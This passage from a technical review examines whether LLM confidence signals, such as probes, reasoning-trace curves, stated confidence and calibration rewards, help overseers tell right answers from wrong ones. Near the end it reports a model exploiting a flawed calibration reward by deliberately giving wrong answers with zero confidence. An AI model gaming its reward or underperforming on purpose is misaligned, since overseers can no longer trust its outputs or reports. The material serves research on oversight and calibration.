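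The confident traces had 0.020 such turns per step and the less confident traces had 0.045. This roughly twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that these turns occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in the probe's answer. If traces in the two groups were equally long, about 76% of the turns would come from the less confident group, which makes up 59% of the traces. Seeing one turn should therefore only modestly change an overseer's estimate of which group a trace belongs to.

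The timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's answer was even less consistent. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common soon after a shift, but this did not hold on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. Changing the window length or the minimum size of a shift also altered the results substantially. Individual traces can still show a real change in the model's answer. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, then at step 38 identified the question as being about Python 3. The probe's answer changed at about the same time as the text.

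*Backtracking is Decorative* suggests that backtracking usually does little for accuracy. With the internal signal behind it removed, models backtracked about half as often but were right just as often. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' results, because doubt can be a sign of uncertainty without helping to resolve it. Such doubt can still help an overseer spot likely errors, provided that it's more common before wrong answers.

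None of these studies tests that directly. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted which answer the model would give, not whether that answer was right. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning made the correct answer much more probable, so the late doubts they studied mostly followed right answers. Their results show that late doubt rarely overturns a right answer, but not whether it is more common after a wrong one. A direct test would count doubts before and after the boundary separately and compute an AUROC for each count.

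For the pharmacist with the question about warfarin, the position of the digression on ciprofloxacin matters more than its length. If the forced-answer curve shows cephalexin far ahead before the digression begins, the digression probably did not affect the answer. Ending in cephalexin's favour does not then make it an independent check, and its presence is little reason to reject the answer. If ciprofloxacin took the lead during the digression, that would be better evidence that the choice was close. However, users of the leading closed models cannot obtain this curve.

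### The shape of the confidence curve

Other researchers have asked whether the whole curve separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled five short completions after each step of a trace and computed the entropy of their answers:

$$H_k=-\sum_a \hat p_k(a)\log \hat p_k(a)$$

Here $\hat p_k(a)$ is the share of completions after step $k$ that give answer $a$. The entropy is zero if all five agree. The signal therefore measures how much the sampled answers agree at each step, and it doesn't use token probabilities. Zhao called a trace monotone if its entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

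Monotone traces ended in correct answers more often than other traces did. The AUROCs below are calculated from Zhao's counts. Whether a trace is monotone is a yes-or-no signal, so its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of correct answers that had monotone traces and the share of wrong answers that did.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other traces | AUROC |
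|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 68.8% | 46.8% | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, 300 questions, Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 37.6% | 0.67 |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 questions | 93.2% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| MATH-500 | 63.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 |

Despite the large differences in accuracy, the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers was only moderate. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness, perhaps because a model can also converge quickly on a wrong answer.

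Qwen's overall accuracy on GSM8K also differed between the two runs, at 63% on the random sample of 300 and about 90% on the full set. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the runs must have differed in some way other than the sample, such as the prompt, the length limit or the grading. Zhao's comparisons with other signals come from the smaller run, so they are less certain than the basic pattern.

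In that run, trace length predicted correctness about as well as monotonicity. Zhao scored each signal by the average error rate among accepted answers as an overseer accepts more of them, starting with the most trusted. Preferring shorter traces scored 0.310 and monotonicity scored 0.311, where lower is better and a random order scored 0.398. Longer traces are also more likely to break the monotonicity rule, because entropy has more chances to rise. If it has a 6% chance of rising at each step, 27% of five-step traces will break the rule, compared with 46% of ten-step traces.

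Length explains only part of the effect, though. The correlation between monotonicity and correctness fell only slightly, from 0.200 to 0.179, when Zhao controlled for length. Keeping the most trusted 74% of answers under each signal gave an accuracy of 68.8% for monotone traces, 65.6% for the shortest traces and 70.6% for agreement among three complete answers. Agreement also needed fewer tokens, about 830 per question instead of roughly 1,500.

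Trace length may also explain Zhao's finding that token confidence becomes less calibrated as reasoning proceeds. Its ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Zhao's formula put nearly all the scores at about 0.81, so the ECE is roughly 0.81 minus accuracy. Overall accuracy was 63%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18, close to the first-step figure. The eighth-step figure implies an accuracy of about 50% among traces that had an eighth step. Longer traces were wrong more often, and that alone could produce the trend.

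### Stopping traces that are not converging

The difference in length between correct and incorrect traces is especially large on hard mathematics. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B's correct traces on AIME problems averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Many of the incorrect traces probably reached the 32,000-token limit, where the experimenters forced an answer.

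At each step, the team also forced an answer and took the average probability of its tokens as the confidence $c_i$. Confidence eventually rose on wrong traces too, so the early steps separated right from wrong traces better than the late ones. Their method, CoDE-Stop, ends the reasoning when confidence is high enough or when signs of trouble have accumulated. A step counts as a sign of trouble if

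$$2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55.$$

The left side is what the next confidence value would be if the latest change continued. A step where confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.6 counts, because the left side is 0.5, but a step where confidence stays at 0.6 does not. The method adds up the steps that count, giving earlier ones more weight.

The score is a running total, so it can grow with the length of the trace. When the researchers rescaled the weights to sum to 1, the method saved almost no tokens, which they attribute to losing the information in length. They also tested a simpler rule that stopped at high confidence or after 40 steps. It saved many tokens on wrong traces, but CoDE-Stop saved more at the same accuracy. Much of the signal therefore comes from length, and the confidence curve adds some more. This evidence is about saving computation and doesn't show how well the score would rank finished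 answers for checking.

### Token probabilities along the trace

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found the best separation at the other end of the trace. They used the 20 most probable tokens at each position $i$ to measure how concentrated the model's prediction was:

$$c_i=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P_i(j)$$

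A higher value means more confidence. With two tokens instead of 20, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the logarithm of 0.01 is large in magnitude.

The team trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer from these values alone, without the question or the text. Its training and test questions were separate, and the traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than the average confidence over the end of the trace, for every length of ending the researchers tried. Stretches of 64 tokens were generally more informative the closer they were to the end.

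This can be consistent with the findings of Hosseini and colleagues, who measured the probability of an answer the model was forced to give. That probability approaches 1 late in the trace whether or not the answer is right. Liu and colleagues measured how predictable the model's own next words were, and the final stretch of the trace may include the model stating its answer. The two teams also lined up their traces differently. Hosseini and colleagues counted steps from the start, so their late steps include only long traces, and the right answers in those traces probably came from unusually hard questions.

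The practical gain from NeuralConf was small. Liu and colleagues used its scores to weight votes among 128 traces per question. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each set had 300 test questions, so the gains amount to about two, one and two more correct answers. On ReClor, which has harder reading questions, the scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were only slightly better than chance, but they improved with a 7-billion-parameter model.

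The study has no baseline that uses only trace length. NeuralConf receives just the last 2,048 values, which limits how much it can learn about length, and right and wrong traces still formed clearer groups when the team analysed only traces at least that long. But a 20,000-token trace may end differently from a 3,000-token one, and NeuralConf could have learned to recognise the difference.

### Tokens on which two models disagree

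Length is a more obvious concern for the method in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Probability Is Not Enough*. It runs a second, smaller model over a finished trace and counts the tokens at which the two models' predictions differ sharply. The researchers measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $m$ tokens exceed a threshold, confidence is

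$$C=\max(0.95-0.09m,\ 0.05).$$

Across eight open-weight models and four sets of mathematics problems, this count had an average AUROC of 0.753. That was slightly better than three standard averages of token probability or entropy over the whole trace, which scored between 0.727 and 0.738. Combining the count with the average token probability raised the AUROC to 0.808.

The formula does not correct for length. If one token in 500 is divergent, a trace of 1,000 tokens gets a confidence of 0.77 and a trace of 5,000 tokens gets 0.05, even though the models disagree equally often in both. A preliminary experiment by the same team strengthens this concern. It tested an earlier method that multiplied the probabilities of selected tokens. Replacing all of those probabilities with one constant generally improved calibration, even though the score then depended only on the number of tokens. The main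 comparison has no length-only baseline, so it does not show how much of the AUROC comes from disagreement. The trace averages are less affected by length because they divide by it, though tokens in long traces may still be less predictable.

The reported improvement in calibration also needs careful interpretation. The ECE of the average token probability was about 0.44 both for a model that was right 89% of the time and for one that was right 9% of the time. Because the scores were uniformly high, this similarity suggests that the evaluation used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balancing doesn't affect the AUROC, but the ECE would differ on each model's natural mix of answers.

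The team also tested a version for closed models, in which two outside models read the trace. On problems from four mathematics competitions, the team compared DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence with a count of the divergent tokens in its traces. Stated confidence had a worse ECE than the count (0.40 against 0.14) but a much better AUROC (0.84 against 0.67). Recalibration could lower the ECE of stated confidence without losing its better ranking. Counting divergent tokens also requires the raw trace, which users of the leading closed models cannot see.

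## Experiments on the network's internal states

Researchers cannot tell from the text of a trace whether stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities (first-order) or a separate evaluation (second-order). With access to the model's weights, they can investigate this through experiments on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes. Patching means copying activations from one run into another to see which behaviour carries over.

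### When a model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with the answers it had already given, and asked it to rate each answer with the same ten labels as in Kumaran's abstention experiment. They tested whether Gemma computes its confidence only when asked, at the last token of the prompt, or evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those at the newline just after the answer cannot depend on the request that follows.

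The team averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector could not just reflect whether an answer was right. Adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the last token of the prompt, the effect peaked at later layers, 30 to 35. The vector had no effect at the token after the newline or at the token just before the answer.

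In the patching test, the team hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the newline in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Replacing the newline's activations with an average (noising) disrupted some ratings.

These results could still arise if the newline stored only the content of the answer, so the team swapped newline activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence answer. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between equally confident answers.

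Finally, the team blocked tokens from reading particular earlier tokens and counted how often the first token of the rating changed.

| Blocked connection | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token reading the question and answer | Both | About 10%, as in the control |
| Last prompt token reading the newline | Short | 21% |
| Newline reading the answer | Short | About 20% |
| All later tokens reading the newline | Long | 20% |
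| All later tokens reading the answer | Long | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read the answer | Long | 40% |

The first row is good evidence that Gemma does not compute confidence from scratch at the last token. The last two rows show that the newline is an important route for information about the answer, but not the only one. Even when the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings changed, so other tokens normally get some information directly from the answer. Many of those tokens come after the request, so Gemma may do part of the evaluation in response to it. Kumaran and colleagues call stored retrieval the dominant pathway, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

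It is also uncertain whether Gemma evaluates every answer it writes. The rating prompt begins by introducing an answer that the model gave earlier, and the original prompt for the answers began with instructions about confidence. Either opening could lead Gemma to evaluate answers when it otherwise would not.

The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for two more question sets. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked but noising the newline had no effect. Information about the rating built up along the reasoning trace, so the model could apparently retrieve it without the newline.

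### How much token probabilities explain

Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%, so stated confidence was not a simple readout of token confidence.

Not all of the unexplained variance is evidence of a second evaluation. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, the ratings correlated at 0.63, so much of the variation under one prompt did not carry over to the other. Kim and Kang's audit showed that token confidence in a free-text answer also depends on the answer's wording. The ratings and token confidence could therefore both be imperfect measures of a single estimate.

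### Steering the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal confidence affects what a model does. Four models answered 1,000 four-option questions from SimpleQA, rated their answers in a separate call, and then received the questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Gemma 3 27B abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

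This is weaker evidence about confidence than the range suggests. The team built the steering vector by contrasting questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly encodes the choice to abstain. The team also attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the answers. But Gemma abstains when that option is the most probable, so the supposed cause is nearly the same as the outcome.

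Accuracy changed much less than the share of questions Gemma answered. At the low-confidence extreme, it answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Gemma was therefore only slightly more likely to be wrong on the questions it stopped answering at the low-confidence extreme than on those it still answered.

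The team also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, whereas those Wang and colleagues tested had mostly ignored rising penalties. A stated threshold may be easier to follow because the model does not have to derive it from a penalty. But the models followed the threshold only loosely. With a threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time even when its token confidence was 80%, and Gemma responded reliably only after the team tried 20 rewordings of the prompt.

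Activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% in its token confidence. Once the team controlled for those activations, neither signal helped predict the other. This suggests that both signals have a common source that exists before the model chooses an answer. In the trivia experiments, steering just before the answer had no effect. The question formats may explain the difference, because Gemma can compare four listed options before it answers, but a free-text answer does not exist until the model has written it.

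### Detecting and correcting errors

In second-order models of confidence, a system can detect its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a new answer. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. It therefore identified about a third of its errors, and more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong.

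Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could not judge its own answer to be probably wrong, because it always gives the chosen answer the highest probability. That argument works when there are only two options, but the most probable free-text answer may have a probability of only 0.3. From that number alone, a system can reasonably conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

The results for wrong answers alone are harder to explain this way. Stated confidence predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token confidence did not (0.48). Stated confidence and the verdict may still share an error, since both are Gemma's judgements of the same answer.

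The second answers are more informative because the experimenters could grade them. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and lucky resampling can't explain the gain because Gemma always chose the most probable next token. Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had endorsed, and about a third of these replacements were right. Further processing apparently added some information about correctness, as both post-decisional and second-order models predict, but the change of prompt may account for part of the gain.

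Gemma was better at spotting errors in answers supplied by the experimenters than in its own. Its d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it is most likely to judge correct. Gemma was also less inclined to say yes to supplied answers.

The newline after the answer mattered here too. Hiding the answer nearly eliminated error detection, and restoring the newline's activations recovered about 74% of it. Adding noise only to the newline's activations did not reduce error detection, apparently because the last answer token held the same information.

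A probe at the newline could predict, to a limited extent, which corrections would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.61, while Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs were near chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC on the same test was 0.77. When the wrong answers were supplied to Gemma, the probe reached 0.81 to 0.86, but Gemma might have answered some of those questions correctly itself, so the probe may mainly have recognised questions that Gemma could answer.

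### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, probed the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it stated when asked to rate a problem without solving it. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance, respectively. The directions they used were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. Removing ten dimensions linked to accuracy left the prediction of stated confidence almost intact, and removing those linked to stated confidence preserved most of the prediction of accuracy.

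Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The near-right angle between the probes' directions is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, and probes trained on poorly related quantities tend to find different directions. Much of the geometric result may only restate that stated confidence tracks accuracy poorly. The accuracy probe's success matters more, because it shows that the activations contain useful information about correctness before the model writes anything.

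The paper also describes a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asked for a solution as well as a rating, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions went from as high as +0.26 to as low as −0.63. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate them.

The team corrected the ratings by using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steering stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The steered rating gets its new information about accuracy from the probe, so an overseer who is able to steer the model could read the probe directly instead.

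### Why a richer evaluation can rank answers worse

The trivia experiments found that the network's evaluation contains much that token probabilities do not. Yet stated confidence was worse at ranking answers in every comparison below. The last column estimates how well it would rank them if it were token confidence plus unrelated noise. For roughly normal scores, with $A$ for the AUROC, $r$ for the correlation between the signals and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

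$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{stated}})\approx r\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{token}}).$$

| Model and questions | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Correlation | Stated confidence expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, free-text trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B, four options | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, four options | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 671B, four options | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
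| Qwen 80B, four options | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

(For GPT-4o, the abstention paper also reports a token-confidence AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for temperature scaling, and does not explain the difference.)

On four-option questions, stated confidence ranks answers about as well as a noisy copy of token confidence would. On free-text trivia it ranks them much better than such a copy would, so it must contain information about correctness that the token score lacks. This information could come from a second evaluation of the answer. It could also be evidence that the token score loses because it depends on how the answer is worded, which is not a problem with option letters.

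The apparent contradiction comes partly from the word "richer". The activations explain more of the variation in the ratings, but that variation may not be related to correctness. A rating could reflect how famous the subject is or how natural the answer sounds, and a probe that predicts the rating would pick up those influences too.

One explanation for the poor ranking is that the model has a good estimate but loses information when it puts the estimate into words. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe supports this. But in the four-option experiment, a correctness probe applied just before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.59. This was higher than for Gemma's stated confidence but lower than for its token confidence, so there was apparently little extra information to report.

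Stated confidence could instead reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a second evaluation can show choice-supportive bias, which means favoring an answer already chosen. Gemma's tendency to endorse its own errors fits this explanation. So do the abstention results, but the abstention results are open to the same objection as Kumaran's residual analyses.

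Training for a confident tone is a third possibility. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the chat versions of Qwen and Llama stated about 88% confidence on average, while the base versions averaged 45% to 67%. Another set of results in the paper has much lower averages for base Llama, and the paper does not explain the difference. A steering vector from base Llama still moved the chat version's average from 11% to 96%, so chat training had not removed the mechanism. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also traces inflated ratings to compact circuits, and reports that intervening on a few components substantially improved calibration.

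Tone explains why the ratings are high better than it explains why they are in the wrong order. In the abstention study, recalibration cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.03 or less, but could not fix the ranking. Stated confidence was also only weakly linked to accuracy in a base model, before any chat training. Tone can worsen the ranking by pushing many answers into the top rating, but something else must also affect it, and none of these experiments identifies what.

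### Probes as a fourth signal

An overseer with access to the weights can train a probe on graded answers instead of relying on the model's report. The network computes its token probabilities from its activations, so the activations contain at least as much information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this ordering to organise a survey of uncertainty methods, and notes that a probe needs training and labelled examples to extract the information.

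A probe's usefulness depends heavily on the labels it is trained on. A newline probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted them with an AUROC of 0.99, but an overseer could get those verdicts by asking the model. Only a probe trained on correctness provides a separate check, and its advantage is less consistent. On four-option questions, Gemma 3 27B's correctness probes did about as well as token confidence, and the probe on Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster ranked answers no better than stated confidence did.

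Probes have practical advantages where token confidence is weakest. They need no repeated samples, and an overseer can read one before the model answers or partway through a trace. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to tell true reasoning steps from false ones. Probes on the best heads reached 85% accuracy. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, since it is the highest among many heads on the validation questions. Still, such a probe could show where a trace went wrong, which a score for the final answer cannot.

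A probe that works on one task still needs to be tested on others. Kumaran and colleagues found that the error-detection signal carried over between trivia questions and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the directions that predicted successful correction were specific to each task.

Users of closed models cannot train probes, because they have no access to the activations, though the developers could. The internal experiments described here used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek came from their outputs alone. Magistral, the one reasoning model in the experiments on stored confidence, wrote at most 1,024 tokens per reply, a small fraction of what reasoning models write in their traces on competition mathematics.

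## Training experiments that change the confidence signals

Training can make a confidence signal track correctness better or worse, so an overseer who has tested a signal on one version of a model can't assume that it works on the next. The experiments on internal states didn't examine this effect of training.

### Preference training and calibration

The oldest evidence is that training on people's preferences between answers worsened the calibration of token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces this finding to Kadavath and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Recent papers still repeat it, often citing the GPT-4 report as evidence, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) does.

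Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. They measured sampling agreement by taking 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, but many of the chat versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration remained fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. It became much worse after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

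The difference probably lies in what each kind of training rewards. Initial training and supervised fine-tuning minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. Suppose a model puts 70% on its leading answer to some two-option questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696.$$

Lowering the 70% probability to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, so training tends to make that correction. Rewarding right answers tends to raise the probability instead. Giving the leading answer 70% of the time scores $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$ points per question, while always giving it scores 0.60. The reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the leading answer, however small its lead.

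The reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters during preference training, may distort stated confidence. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models favour answers that express high confidence.

### Reinforcement learning for correctness alone

Developers also train reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final number is right. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The model's average token confidence on the AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

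Over five sets of mathematics problems, average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75 for token confidence and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence. (The paper reports the 0.78 figure as 0.796, but its five results average 0.776.) The ECE of both signals improved because accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, so checking calibration alone would have missed that both signals became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

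Three other papers use this kind of training as a baseline for their own methods: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *CALIBER*, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence before and after this training.

| Study and model | Test questions | Before | After |
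|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Same kind as in training (factual) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Six other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same kind (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B model | Same kind (mathematics) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B model | Same kind (mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same kind (mathematics) | 0.72 | 0.73 |
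| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Eight general sets | 0.66 | 0.64 |

In three of the four studies, stated confidence ended up close to chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The reward did not depend on the stated number, so training did not reward keeping it informative. Wang and colleagues saw almost no change, and it isn't clear why. Ma and colleagues used the same model as Wang and colleagues but with its thinking mode off, which may matter.

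*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses. Adding a reward for keeping some randomness in the model's choices reduced this overconfidence.

### Making honest confidence the best policy

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues built one into the reward. Their method, RLCR, pays a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence $q$:

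$$R = y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so any misreport lowers the expected score. If cephalexin has a 70% chance of being the right answer to the pharmacist's question, the expected score is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.43 for stating 95%. The expected score for an honest report is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

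Some natural alternatives lack this property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes penalising the absolute difference $|q-y|$ between a token probability and the outcome. The expected penalty, $p+q(1-2p)$, is linear in $q$, so whenever $p$ is above 50% the model minimises it by reporting 100%, which would encourage the overconfidence the penalty is meant to prevent.

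A proper scoring rule can also reduce accuracy if it is the whole reward. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. The model can therefore get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B with this reward on four question sets, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all of them.

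They also worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The model gains nothing by misreporting or failing on purpose if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(0)\ge g(0).$$

The first condition makes honest reports optimal. The second requires a right answer given with zero confidence to get at least as much reward as a wrong one. RLCR meets the second condition because both get 0. Doubling its Brier penalty violates this condition, since a right answer given with zero confidence then gets −1. Under the doubled penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The model then does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which still gets 0.

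Qwen2.5 3B partly exploited this loophole on questions about supplied articles, some of which were missing. Compared with training for correctness alone, training with the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. A model may therefore exploit a flawed reward fully on one task and not at all on another.

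Tan and colleagues also link these rewards to penalties like those in the abstention experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above confidence $t$. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$, RLCR's reward equals the average score over all such penalties, with each threshold $t$ weighted by $2(1-t)$.

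### Gains within and outside the training questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to vary the degree of uncertainty. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

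| Signal | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained for correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token confidence, same model | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Second model trained to grade the answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made stated confidence far more useful with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA). The paper describes token confidence as performing poorly. Its calibration was poor, but on HotpotQA it ranked answers slightly better than the trained ratings did, and someone with graded answers could have recalibrated it. RLCR's clearest advantage was on the datasets not used in training, although its ECE of 0.21 there is still large. On those datasets, the model's confidences in contradictory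 answers also added up to more than 100%.

RLCR's reward improved calibration more than its prompt, which has the model analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Dropping the analysis from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Transfer was weaker after training on mathematics. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 elsewhere. A second model trained as a grader reached 0.78 on mathematics.

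Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two rewards harms reasoning, because updates that raise accuracy can conflict with those that reduce overconfidence. Across their mathematics datasets, the RLCR model was right 56.5% of the time and the ordinary GRPO model 60.4%. But the 60.4% figure comes from the token-confidence results. When the GRPO model also stated its confidence, it was right 57.4% of the time, so most of the gap seems to come from asking for a rating. Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate than training for correctness alone.

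Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and uses a separate confidence reward for the stated number. Accuracy matched GRPO's, and stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.95 on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. The confidence reward also uses a plain gap instead of a squared one, so despite these good results, the method doesn't guarantee that honest reports are optimal.

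### Why ratings stay bunched at the top

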